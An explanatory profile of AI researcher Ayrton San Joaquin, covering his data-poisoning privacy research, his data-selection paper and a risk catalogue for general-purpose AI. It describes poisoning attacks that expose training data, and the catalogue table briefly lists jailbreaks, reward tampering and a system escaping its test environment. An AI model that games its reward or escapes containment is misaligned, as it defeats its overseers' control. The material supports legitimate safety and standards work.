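# Ayrton San Joaquin: career, research and work on AI risk standards

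## Who is Ayrton San Joaquin, and how did he come to work on AI safety?

Ayrton San Joaquin is an AI researcher who works on risk management standards for general-purpose AI, the class of systems that includes ChatGPT. He is best known for *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks and measures against them that he wrote with five colleagues at the AI Standards Lab, a non-profit that drafts text for standards bodies and regulators. He and Rokas Gipiškis contributed equally as first authors. Before this work, he did machine-learning research in Singapore, first on attacks that extract private data from models and then on more efficient ways of training language models.

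San Joaquin's career is short, and few sources cover it. Most of the dates come from his own résumé, as of August 2025. The other main source is a profile from his old college, *Yale-NUS alumnus contributing to AI research* by Hisham (2025), which relies largely on what he told the college. Neither source independently confirms the other, though published author lists confirm several of his affiliations.

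### General-purpose AI, standards and the EU's rules

Gipiškis and colleagues define a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks. Large language models are the prominent example. The tasks can all fall within one subject, such as biology, so a model that solves chemical synthesis equations and writes treatment plans would qualify. A GPAI system is a product that contains at least one such model. ChatGPT is a GPAI system because it combines a language model with a content filter. British and American regulators tend to use "frontier model" or "foundation model" where the EU uses GPAI.

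A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how to build, test or manage a product or process. In the EU, some standards also carry legal weight. According to the guide *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022; updated by Holtman and Emborg in 2025), the legislator names the safety outcome and technical experts write down the methods for reaching it. Once the European Commission has assessed and cited such a standard, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning courts and market authorities presume it has met the matching legal requirement. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must interpret the law for itself.

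The content of a standard depends on how mature its field is. A food-safety standard can set a maximum lead content, which someone with no expertise can check with a lab test. Pouget and colleagues doubt that experts will find comparable numbers for AI standards, because AI products are so varied and new. They expect these standards to rely on expert judgement, and mention that a standard could include a checklist of known risks. A catalogue of risks can supply entries for such a checklist.

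The underlying law is the EU AI Act, whose final text appeared in July 2024. The London policy institute Chatham House, in *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), judges that no other AI law in the world comes close to it in scope. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They are stricter for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk to public health, fundamental rights or similar interests that can spread quickly through the chain of products built on a model. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses such risk.

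The Act also regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The distinction between these systems and general-purpose models matters for San Joaquin's work. The first batch of standards that the Commission requested covers high-risk systems. JTC21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for drafting them and missed its delivery date of 30 April 2025. Providers of general-purpose models have a different document, the Code of Practice. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared for meeting the Act's obligations on safety, transparency and copyright. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose.

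San Joaquin told Hisham that he was developing risk management standards "via the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice". He uses the word "standards" loosely here, since the Code is not a standard in the EU's legal sense.

### Education and research posts, 2018 to 2024

San Joaquin studied at Yale-NUS College, a liberal arts college in Singapore that Yale and the National University of Singapore (NUS) set up together. His résumé lists a BSc with honours in data science, which he began in August 2018 and finished in May 2023, with a semester at the University of Copenhagen. Hisham puts him in the Class of 2022 and gives his major as Mathematical, Computational and Statistical Sciences. The years probably differ because a student who starts a four-year course in August 2018 belongs to the class of 2022 even if he finishes later. The two names for the major may well describe one course of study,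 though neither account connects them. Both accounts include a minor in philosophy. His résumé lists no later degree.

San Joaquin got his first AI job midway through his degree, freelancing from March to June 2020 as a deep learning engineer for Arterys, a medical imaging company in San Francisco. He writes that he created a classifier for COVID-19 pneumonia with the national programme AI Singapore four days after the pandemic was declared, and then worked with Arterys to put it on the company's platform for American hospitals and researchers. He was the model engineer in a team of four. Four days is long enough to build a prototype but too short for a clinical trial, and he gives no accuracy figure and names no hospital that used the classifier.

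From May 2021 to March 2022, San Joaquin was an undergraduate researcher in Reza Shokri's group at NUS, the Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning Lab. He names Shokri and Michael Choi as the advisers of his bachelor's thesis on data privacy and data poisoning (adding chosen examples to a model's training data to change how the model behaves). By his account, he did the thesis research with collaborators at Google DeepMind. Part of it went into *Truth Serum*, a 2022 paper on which he was the only undergraduate author.

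From June to August 2022, San Joaquin took part in the Machine Learning Safety Scholars programme of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in the United States. This is the first time AI safety appears by name in his record. The technical subjects he lists are robustness (a model's resistance to inputs altered to fool it), anomaly detection (noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data), calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and trojan attacks (in which poisoned training data plants a hidden behaviour in the model). He also led a piece of research on language models.

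The programme is the earliest explicit safety training on his résumé. It was closely related to his existing research, because Trojan attacks are a form of data poisoning, which he had been studying for his thesis since the year before. The programme was broader, covering poisoning as one of several ways a model can fail, and privacy was no longer the main concern.

He lists no job between August 2022 and September 2023, a period that includes the end of his degree. In 2023, Meta's Reality Labs invited him to a workshop to design a use for Project Aria, its research glasses. He says he was the only participant with just a bachelor's degree among twenty graduate and postdoctoral researchers.

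In September 2023 he became an AI scientist in the Descartes research programme at CNRS@CREATE, the Singapore arm of the French National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS). He led a French and Singaporean team on the efficient fine-tuning of language models, which produced the paper *In2Core*, and he built the Tagalog dataset for SeaEval, a test of language models on Southeast Asian languages. San Joaquin's personal website still introduces him as a CNRS researcher, but the résumé on the same site lists that post as ending in August 2024, the month he became a research analyst at the AI Standards Lab.

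### A*STAR, SaferAI and his latest dated role

San Joaquin has collaborated with researchers at A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, but his résumé shows no post there. *In2Core* (2024) lists him under CNRS@CREATE and his co-authors Wang, Liu and Chen under A*STAR.

The other is SaferAI, a separate organisation that also works on AI risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), a survey led from the University of Oxford and published in February, lists both organisations in its numbered affiliations. SaferAI is number ten and the AI Standards Lab, San Joaquin's affiliation, is number eleven, so a reader could easily confuse the two. They also apply for funding separately, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) has an entry for each. San Joaquin's résumé lists no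 post at SaferAI.

The Oxford survey is also the latest dated evidence of his employment, placing him at the Lab in February 2026. Ziosi and colleagues thank him in the acknowledgements but do not list him as an author. Whether he has moved since is not publicly documented.

### The AI Standards Lab

The Lab began in March 2023, before San Joaquin became involved, as a pilot project under Koen Holtman at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research ideas. That December, Holtman (2023) advertised in *Open positions* for two or three full-time research analysts, at 25 to 35 dollars an hour for eight to twelve months. The analysts would read current AI safety research and convert it into the language of standards, with the help of an in-house style guide. They would produce risk checklists covering sources of risk, harms and countermeasures, which the Lab would submit to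 JTC21, the committee drafting standards for the AI Act.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who sit on their committees or cover their travel. Some limited funding exists for academics, small companies and civil society groups, but Pouget and colleagues report that many stakeholders think much more is needed to bring enough of them in. Charitable funding for an outside group like the Lab is one answer to that problem. Holtman helped update the guide that makes this argument about funding, so it also serves as the Lab's case for its own existence, although the criticism is a common one.

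Ariel Gil, who co-founded the Lab in 2023, gives the fullest account of its legal form and funding. Gil describes it as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, with more than one million dollars in funding. Grants reported in other sources add up to about half of that at most. Good Ventures, a foundation, reports on an undated page that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended 200,000 dollars for the Lab's work on standards and risk management frameworks. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn on grants, recommended 328,000 dollars for the Lab and Holtman Systems Research together. This included a matching pledge of 100,000 dollars, payable only if other donors also gave.

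The 2025 money went to a third-party charity, Players Philanthropy Fund. Such arrangements are usual when an established charity holds funds for a project that has no charitable status of its own. Gil's description could mean that the Lab has its 501(c)(3) status through such an arrangement, or that it is itself a charity and routed one grant through a partner.

All six people who wrote the catalogue did so as part of the Lab. Gipiškis came to the work from medical image analysis. His doctoral studies, on neural networks that pick out regions in images of the human brain, ran from October 2020 to September 2024, according to Vilnius University's *Rokas Gipiškis*. Holtman, who led the pilot, is the Lab's standards expert and also works as Holtman Systems Research.

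Ze Shen Chin is a founding member of the Lab and a research affiliate at Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Chin Ze Shen*. He spent more than a decade as a reservoir engineer in the oil and gas industry, where his work included forecasting and risk management for safety-critical operations. Gil trained as a mechatronics engineer and worked early on at a company building robots for eye surgery. Gil has since stepped back to an advisory and board role at the Lab to do technical research at Pivotal Research. The only source on Adrian Regenfuß is the catalogue, which lists an affiliation with the Lab in October 2024 but no background.

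Chin and Gil came from industries in which engineers have had to document hazards for decades, while San Joaquin and Gipiškis, the two first authors, came from machine learning.

### From machine learning to standards

San Joaquin left CNRS@CREATE and joined the Lab in August 2024, and the catalogue appeared that October. Two or three months is very little time to write a paper that long, and Holtman had already described the Lab's output as checklists of risk sources and measures in December 2023. San Joaquin therefore most likely joined a project already under way, or had contributed to it before his formal start. Neither he nor the Lab has published an account of who wrote which part.

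It is not known how he found the job. His title, research analyst, matches Holtman's advertisement, and the Lab wanted people with experience in machine learning, among other backgrounds. But Holtman asked for people who could start in February or March 2024, and San Joaquin started in August. If he was hired on the advertised terms, he has stayed well past the eight to twelve months offered. The focus of the work had also changed, or at least widened, since Holtman was hiring for JTC21 and San Joaquin mentions only the Code of Practice.

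San Joaquin told Hisham that how AI affects the people who use it matters more to him than "glamorous fields that break records for AI capabilities", and that work on making this interaction safe is short of both talent and funding. He also credited his college classes, where he had learned about ideas such as negative externalities (costs that fall on people outside a transaction), with preparing him for research. These reasons for working on safety do not explain why he chose to write standards instead of continuing to publish technical safety research, for which his training suited him at least as well.

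San Joaquin's website suggests that his interest in governance came before the job. Text there that still calls him a CNRS researcher lists the design of institutions to govern AI systems among his research interests. He presumably wrote it during his year at CNRS@CREATE, when his published work was entirely technical. The vacancy at the Lab alone is therefore unlikely to have turned him towards policy, though the text doesn't explain what did.

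## What did his machine-learning research find?

San Joaquin is an author of two machine-learning papers about how much a single training example can change a model. *Truth Serum* (2022), by Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, describes how an attacker can increase that effect to expose private data. *In2Core* (2024), which he led, estimates the effect to find training data a model can do without. He also prepared Filipino test material for SeaEval but is not an author of its paper.

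### Data poisoning and membership inference

Before *Truth Serum*, researchers mostly studied data poisoning and privacy attacks separately. Data poisoning involved adding training data that caused a model to make mistakes, while privacy attacks involved querying a trained model to learn about its training data. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether an attacker could combine the two, by adding data to a training set to learn about the data other people had contributed.

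The paper's main example is membership inference, or working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can do harm even if the attacker already has the record. If the training data came from a medical trial, for instance, knowing that someone's record was in it may reveal their diagnosis.

The paper defines the attack as a game between a challenger and an adversary. The challenger draws a random dataset and picks a target from a list the adversary knows. The adversary then supplies poisoned examples. The challenger trains a model on the dataset, the target and the poisoned examples, and lets the adversary query it. The adversary wins by guessing which target the challenger picked. In membership inference, the list has two entries, the record in question and no record. When the target is a secret number, the list contains every value the number could take. An older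 version of the game has no poisoning step, so comparing the adversary's success in the two versions measures what poisoning adds.

To tell whether a target record was in the training data, the adversary needs to raise the target's influence, meaning how differently the model behaves when the target is present and when it is absent. Adding many copies of the target would reduce that difference, because the model would memorise it whether or not the original was in the data. Earlier work had found that outliers are the easiest records to detect because they have a large influence on the model, and the poisoned examples in *Truth Serum* make an ordinary record act like an outlier.

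### What poisoning revealed

The team tested membership inference on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes, with 250 randomly chosen images as targets. Without poisoning, a leading existing attack identified 7% of the targets that were in the training data, at a false-positive rate of 0.1% (one error for every thousand images that were not in it). With eight poisoned samples added per target, it identified 59%. The low false-positive rate is important because an attack that often produces false positives gives little evidence about any one person. Identifying half of the targets that were in the training data meant accepting a false-positive rate of 24% without poisoning, but only 0.05% with it.

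The figure of eight samples is per target. To save time, the team attacked all 250 images at once, which took up to 4,000 added samples and lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 88%. A repeat with only 50 targets gave similar results, so the attacks do not seem to depend on one another.

Poisoning did the most damage to the images that had been safest. For the 5% that were hardest to identify, the detection rate rose from 0.1% to 43%. The rate for the most exposed 5% was already 73% and barely changed. This is arguably the paper's most important finding, because it means that people with unremarkable records cannot assume they are hard to identify, since their privacy depends on what other people put into the dataset.

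The experiments on language models used small versions of GPT-2 and about three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text, in which the team had planted random six-digit numbers. An attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find a number without poisoning and 230 with it, provided the attacker could also influence the text just before the number. Without that influence, poisoning reduced the average guesswork by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 16 for the full attack.

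### Joint training and differential privacy

Secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic protocols, lets two hospitals, for example, train a model together without showing each other their patients' records. It guarantees that neither learns anything beyond the agreed result, but that result is a trained model, and trained models leak information about their data.

Tramèr and colleagues simulated this case with one dishonest party that supplied half the data and had no particular target. With poisoning, it could identify half of the other party's records at a false-positive rate of 3%, compared with 24% without poisoning. At the stricter rate of 0.1%, poisoning had a more modest effect, raising the share of records it could identify from 9% to 16%. The dishonest party follows the protocol exactly but deliberately supplies bad data. The cryptography works as designed, but its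 guarantee does not cover this kind of leak.

The defence the paper discusses is differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can affect the model. The team argued that it would prevent the attack, which works by raising one example's influence, and its mathematical guarantee holds for poisoned datasets too. They did not test it, but they tried a less demanding substitute that caps the error each example can register during training. A moderate cap removed most of the benefit of targeted poisoning but did nothing against the dishonest partner. A severe cap reduced ordinary membership inference almost to chance, but also lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%. The paper equates that loss with undoing three years of progress in machine learning, yet calls the similar fall caused by 250 simultaneous attacks minimal.

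San Joaquin contributed to the membership inference work. According to the paper's contribution list, Florian Tramèr, Reza Shokri and Sanghyun Hong came up with the research question. San Joaquin wrote the formal definition of the privacy games with Tramèr and Shokri, ran the targeted CIFAR-10 experiments with Tramèr and Hoang Le, and ran the untargeted ones with Le. Tramèr alone did the work on secret numbers. The authors appear in reverse alphabetical order, so San Joaquin's third place doesn't indicate how much he did. Part of the paper came from the bachelor's project, according to a note in the paper. The note doesn't specify which part, but the contribution list suggests it was membership inference.

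Researchers have since extended this work to much larger language models. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied models that a company fine-tunes on conversations from the public. With 50 poisoned examples added to the training data of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B, an attacker could recover 8.84% of other users' questions almost word for word, up from 2.38% without them. The attacker did not already know those questions and saw only the model's written output. The best filter the researchers tried still missed most of the poisoned examples.

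Differential privacy now looks like a less complete defence than *Truth Serum* implied. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) found that it blocked direct extraction of secrets but left some leakage at settings that kept the model useful. Poisoning can also mislead the person running a membership test. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) used poisoning to push the accuracy of existing tests on language models well below chance.

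### Influence functions and In2Core

*In2Core* appeared in November 2024 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing, with San Joaquin as first of seven authors. It concerns instruction fine-tuning, in which an existing model is trained further on a smaller dataset to teach it to follow instructions. This is expensive for groups without large computing budgets. San Joaquin and his co-authors asked whether a well-chosen part of the data would train a model as well as the full dataset.

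To choose well, they needed to know how much each training example helps. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without that example and compare, which is hopeless for 50,000 examples. An influence function estimates the answer from a single trained model. For a training example z and an evaluation example z′, the influence value is

I(z, z′) = −∇ℓ(z′)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇ℓ(z)

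Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on an example. The gradient ∇ℓ describes how the loss changes as the model's parameters change, and H (the Hessian) describes how the average training loss curves around the current parameters. The value is negative if learning from z reduces the error on z′, making z a "proponent", and positive if it increases the error, making z an "opponent". H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so the team used an existing approximation called DataInf. They also saved memory by using only some of the model's layers.

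The method has three steps:

1. Score every training example by its average influence on an evaluation set, using a reference model that has already been fine-tuned on all the data.
2. Rank the examples by score.
3. Select the strongest proponents, as many as the budget allows, and fine-tune the final model on those alone.

The first step reduces the potential savings because it requires fine-tuning a model on the full dataset before the method can select a smaller subset. The team addressed this by using a small model for the scoring. Scores from Gemma-2B, which has about two billion parameters, also worked for selecting data for Mistral-7B, which is almost four times as large.

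The experiments used 50,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and 250 others for evaluation. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Models trained on the strongest proponents consistently had lower perplexity than those trained on the same number of random dialogues. According to the main text, training on the best 25,000 dialogues gave lower perplexity than training on all 50,000.

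The caption of the chart with these results seems to contradict this. It says the proponents "outperform all groups except Full in all cases", where "Full" is the model trained on everything. This may mean that the proponents beat Full only in some cases. An experiment in the appendix fits that reading. When the team fine-tuned Llama2-7B, the half selected using Gemma-2B beat the full dataset, but the half selected using a seven-billion-parameter reference model did worse. The abstract claims only "similar performance" with half the data, which is the safer conclusion.

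The perplexity comparison has a more serious weakness, because the team used the same 250 dialogues to score the training data and to test the finished models. Selecting by score therefore favoured training examples that suited this test, an advantage that neither the random selection nor the full dataset had.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, is a more independent check. Gemma-2B scored 0.30 after training on the selected half and 0.32 after training on everything. The paper treats these scores as similar, but each question has four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. Both scores were so close to this that the exam could hardly have shown a large loss of ability.

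San Joaquin and his co-authors also used influence values to predict which test questions a model would do badly on. The influence of the whole training set on a question had a correlation of 0.56 with the model's perplexity on that question. Similarity of meaning between the question and the training data, a more intuitive predictor, had almost no correlation with perplexity (−0.087). This may be the more original half of the paper, though the evidence again comes from one small model and 250 dialogues.

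*In2Core* acknowledges that it scores each example alone, although examples can duplicate or reinforce one another. In *JI2S*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected data by its joint influence and reported consistently better results than training on the full dataset. This supports the idea that less data can be enough more strongly than *In2Core*'s own results did. There is less support for *In2Core*'s shortcut of scoring with a small model. In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues argue that off-the-shelf small models are suboptimal stand-ins for larger ones.

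### Filipino in SeaEval

*SeaEval for Multilingual Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents SeaEval, a set of tests that covers knowledge of local cultures as well as languages. In one test, models answer the same question in seven languages, including Filipino. Their answers often differed between languages, even for plain factual questions.

San Joaquin writes that he "created and curated" the benchmark's Tagalog dataset. The paper describes a smaller role, acknowledging him and six others for helping to construct and verify its cross-lingual resources. The project's website, SeaEval's *A Comprehensive Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Evaluation of LLMs* (2023), lists him on its linguistic resource team. He is most likely referring to the Filipino versions of the seven-language questions, since Filipino is based on Tagalog and the benchmark's separate set of 100 questions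 on Philippine culture is in English. The team used Google Translate to draft any missing versions of the seven-language questions, then had native speakers correct the drafts.

Larger Filipino benchmarks have followed. *FilBench* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025) covers Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano, with tasks ranging from cultural knowledge to writing. Several of the 27 models tested did poorly.

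## What is in the risk catalogue, and how is it meant to be used?

The risk catalogue covers what can give rise to risk from general-purpose AI and what can reduce it. Most of the paper is a long list of entries. Each is labelled "risk source" or "risk management measure" and has a short description, usually with references and sometimes with an example. Gipiškis and colleagues randomly ordered the four names that follow the two first authors. Several entries cover subjects from San Joaquin's earlier research, including data poisoning and influence functions, though this doesn't show that he wrote them.

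### Risks, harms and risk sources

Gipiškis and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A harm is a negative event or social development that involves damage or loss to people, property or the environment. Because the definition includes social developments, a gradual loss of public trust in the news could count as a harm.

A risk source is an element that can create risk, alone or with others. A risk management measure reduces risk when a provider applies it in its proper context.

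A risk source comes before a harm in the chain of causes. If a chatbot's training data contains bad medical advice, the data is a risk source. Harm occurs only if a patient follows the advice and is injured. The distinction is useful because a provider can correct the data before anyone gets hurt, and because one bad dataset can cause many different harms.

The catalogue doesn't always follow this distinction. The entry "Damage to critical infrastructure" is labelled as a risk source, but it is a harm by the paper's own definition. Another entry, on developers who disagree about how cautiously to release their models, is labelled a "risk management measure" although it describes a danger. Standards writers who copy the entries will need to check the labels.

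### The seven sections

The catalogue's seven sections roughly follow the life of a model, from its training data to its effects on society.

| Section | Example of a risk source | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Web datasets too large to filter properly | Restricting a model's internet access during training |
| Evaluation | Tests on which existing models already score near the maximum | Giving independent auditors access before release |
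| Attacks and failures | Jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to bypass its safety mechanisms | None listed |
| Agency | Reward tampering, in which a system alters the process that scores it | Testing whether a system can copy itself to other computers (experimental) |
| Deployment | Published models that the developer can no longer withdraw | Giving access to a small group of users first |
| Cybersecurity | A system escaping the isolated environment used to test it | Allowing a system only the permissions it needs |
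| Impacts | Financial firms using similar models, which then react to the market in the same way | Backup systems that do not depend on AI |

The balance between risk sources and measures varies widely between sections. The section on attacks lists twelve risk sources and no measures. One possible defence against jailbreaks, adversarial training, is in the development section instead. It involves generating inputs that fool a model and then training the model to handle them correctly.

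The deployment section consists almost entirely of measures, many of them borrowed from older industries. In bow-tie analysis, for example, an analyst puts an unwanted event, such as a model explaining how to make a bioweapon, at the centre of a diagram. Possible causes go on the left, with controls that could prevent the event, such as filtering the training data. Consequences go on the right, with controls that could limit the damage, such as checks on who is using the model.

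The section on agency concerns systems that pursue an objective by acting on their environment. It lists twelve risk sources but only five measures. Three are experimental, and the other two test a model's truthfulness and whether it can recognise its own situation, such as being under evaluation. Tests can reveal a problem but don't fix it, so the catalogue contains no established way to make an agent safer.

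### How the entries are written

The entries describe measures but not when providers should use them. For example, the entry on staged release explains that a developer can first offer a model through a controlled interface and publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) later, if the developer is confident that the risk is minimal. It doesn't specify which models should be released this way or how confident the developer should be.

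San Joaquin and his co-authors did this deliberately. They wanted descriptions that were self-contained and neutral towards every existing regulatory framework, so that standards writers in different countries could attach different requirements to the same entry. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) instead gives developers practices to follow. It builds on the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. The profile is probably more useful to a company that wants guidance, though a committee writing its own rules may prefer the catalogue.

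The paper sometimes takes a position. In an appendix on autonomous systems, it argues that measures for managing them are lacking. It recommends that providers advise their customers against building highly autonomous AI on their models, or even forbid it.

Immature measures carry the label "Experimental". One is debate, in which two AI models argue over whether an answer is right and a judge picks the more convincing side. Another is unlearning, which aims to remove particular information from a model without retraining it from scratch. The label matters for standards because a rule requiring an experimental measure might demand something no company can yet do reliably. However, the label is crude because it doesn't separate strong measures from weak ones among those without it.

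The catalogue's text is in the public domain under CC0, a legal tool for waiving copyright. Standards writers can copy or change an entry without asking permission or crediting anyone. This suits the Lab's purpose because a committee negotiating the wording of a standard needs to be able to alter every sentence.

### A worked example

Gipiškis and colleagues describe risk management as a loop in which a provider identifies risk sources and applies measures until the risks are acceptable. The provider can use the catalogue to identify the sources and choose the measures. The estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, and the criteria for acceptable risk, must come from the provider or a standard.

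For example, one of the benchmarking entries is the risk source "Benchmark leakage or data contamination". A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. The problem arises when those questions get into a model's training data, especially with their answers. The model can then score well because it was trained on the questions.

Suppose a company tests a model on published medical questions without knowing that they were in the model's training data. The model scores highly, the company approves it for a health app, and a user is injured after following its advice. The leak of test questions into the training data is the risk source, and the injury is the harm. The misleading score connects them, because the company would not have approved the model without it.

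The catalogue lists five measures against contamination:

- **Detection:** compare the training data with known benchmarks, and check its web sources against a list of sites that publish them.
- **Prevention:** remove leaked material from the training data. Benchmark makers can help by adding "canary strings", unique pieces of text that make copies easy to find, or by restricting access to the questions.
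- **Tracking (experimental):** monitor and document leaks continuously.
- **Reporting:** publish how much the training data and the benchmark overlap, so that experts can discount the affected scores.
- **Question choice:** avoid questions whose solutions are already public.

Even with these measures, the company must decide how thoroughly to search and how much overlap makes a score worthless. Searching for the original English questions may not be enough because, according to a separate entry, translated copies can escape detection. If the company finds a leak, it must choose between discounting the score and paying for a new test. Finally, it must judge whether the remaining chance of injuring a user is acceptable.

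A new test could also become contaminated. Users might type its questions into the released model, and the company might train on those conversations, which the catalogue lists as another form of contamination. Other measures also create new risk sources. Too much adversarial training, for example, can make a model less resistant to new attacks. Using one AI model to grade another saves human effort, but the grader may score longer answers above better ones.

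### Why the catalogue is not a taxonomy

San Joaquin and his co-authors grouped the catalogue's entries by theme into seven sections. They did not intend the headings as a comprehensive taxonomy, which would sort the entries by stated principles. They see no obvious best way to organise such a list and consider completeness more important than organisation. They propose a taxonomy in Appendix D but don't sort the catalogue's entries into it.

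The appendix classifies harms in one part and the risk sources that cause them in the other. The first part divides harms into direct harms and negative externalities. Direct harms, such as discrimination, result from an AI system's outputs or actions. Negative externalities, such as environmental damage from the energy that AI hardware uses, mostly come from building and running the technology.

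The second part describes risk sources along five dimensions:

- whether the cause is intentional
- whether a human, an AI or both set it off
- whether the failure is isolated or arises from a whole system
- whether it comes from what the AI can do or from what it does badly
- whether it emerges before or after deployment

The 2010 "Flash Crash", a brief collapse of the stock market, illustrates the third of these. Trading algorithms that were each working as intended helped cause it through their interactions. Testing each algorithm separately would not have revealed the problem, so the appendix stresses monitoring for this kind of failure.

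The taxonomy does not fully separate causes from effects either. Its list of harms includes manipulation, with deepfakes as the example, although a deepfake is a means of harming someone. The categories within each dimension are supposed to be mutually exclusive, but the paper says a false statement by an AI could show either a capability (writing fiction) or an inadequacy (failing to be truthful).

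### The MIT repository and MITRE ATLAS

The closest comparison is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which is much larger. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a living database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. Each risk comes with details of its source, including quotations and page numbers, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* The repository is therefore a guide to what others have written about AI risk, while the catalogue has its own descriptions and covers measures as well as risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also uses a different licence for most of its work, CC BY 4.0, which requires users to give credit.

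The MIT repository also has two taxonomies. One classifies risks by cause, using the entity responsible, its intent and the timing. The other sorts them into seven subject areas, such as misinformation. Appendix D criticises the subject areas for mixing causes with effects, since one of them covers AI system failures. But three of the appendix's five dimensions closely match MIT's causal categories. Its main additions are the distinctions between isolated and system failures and between capability and inadequacy.

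It is unclear whether the repository now includes the catalogue's risk sources. The catalogue is not among the 13 documents in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024) or the nine in its *Repository Update* (2025). It could be one of nine others that the initiative added in April 2025. Those nine contributed about 600 risk categories, compared with about 200 from the nine added that December, so at least some must have been long lists. The December 2025 additions include a later paper by Chin, one of the catalogue's co-authors, which describes catastrophic risks by seven attributes, two of which (intent and entity) are also in Appendix D.

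MIT has used the catalogue's measures. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) built a database of 831 measures from 13 documents. The catalogue supplied 83, and only three documents supplied more. The team classed the catalogue as explicitly mapping its measures to risks. That description fits the benchmarking entries but not the section on attacks, which has no measures.

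*MITRE ATLAS*, a knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, has a narrower subject. It documents the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems, so it overlaps mainly with the catalogue's sections on attacks and cybersecurity. A security team planning its defences would probably start with ATLAS. It would be little help with risks that don't involve an attacker, such as a misleading benchmark or a model's energy consumption.

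Most of the catalogue's entries are based on research papers. It mentions some real events, including the Flash Crash, but doesn't examine how well companies' responses worked when something went wrong. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) makes much the same criticism of MIT's taxonomy of measures, which it faults for relying solely on published literature and not on analysis of real incidents.

### Weak evaluations and small providers

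San Joaquin and his co-authors think some of the greatest difficulties in assessing risk come from false negatives, when a provider wrongly concludes that it has dealt with a risk. A model may pass every test because the tests were too narrow. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has the same limit, because failing to find a dangerous behaviour doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

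Gipiškis and colleagues also report a general lack of measures to address risk sources in evaluation. The evaluation section has about as many measures as risk sources, but many of those measures are themselves forms of evaluation, such as benchmarking, and do little about the weaknesses of evaluation as a whole. The subsection on problems common to all evaluations has seven risk sources and three measures, two of them experimental.

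A red-teaming exercise can take hundreds of hours of expert time and delay a product, which makes the problem worse by giving a company a reason to move staff elsewhere. According to the paper, this can lead to "safetywashing", where a company puts the appearance of safety ahead of actual safety work.

The paper argues that regulation should be flexible for small providers. If a small company's model poses no systemic risk, some measures may reduce risk too little to justify their cost. The paper also suggests that a public institution could host a free set of safety tests. This second proposal is stronger, because exempting low-risk models requires knowing which models are low-risk, and the paper argues that evaluations can get this wrong. The AI Act's computing threshold avoids some of this difficulty, since a regulator can apply it without testing what a model can do.

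### Ranking, false assurance and age

The catalogue doesn't rank its risks, so a company with limited money can't tell from the list where to begin. The paper offers methods a provider can use to make its own ranking, such as the risk matrix, which multiplies a likelihood score from 1 to 5 by a severity score from 1 to 5. In the paper's example, likelihood runs from below 1% to above 90%, and severity from a mild inconvenience to a death or more than $10 million in damage.

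This is a reasonable answer in principle, because the same risk source can matter far more in one product than in another. The example scale, however, is badly suited to systemic risk. A 0.5% chance of a death (1 × 5) gets the same score of 5 as a 95% chance of a mild inconvenience (5 × 1). One death and a million deaths also get the same severity score. The paper presents these numbers only as an illustration, but a committee that adopted them would have the same problem.

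A checklist can also give false assurance if a company treats a ticked box as proof of safety. The paper addresses this danger in its warnings about false negatives and safetywashing, but its format does little to prevent it because the entries set no thresholds for passing. A company could run one easy benchmark and truthfully report that it had used benchmarking. Any standard based on the catalogue would have to add thresholds.

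Some entries also overstate what a method can do. Differential privacy only limits how much an observer can learn about whether a particular record was in the data, but its entry describes it as preventing anyone from deducing this. Another entry recommends measuring privacy risk by the success rate of membership inference attacks, although San Joaquin's own earlier work showed that such a test can badly understate the risk if it ignores data poisoning.

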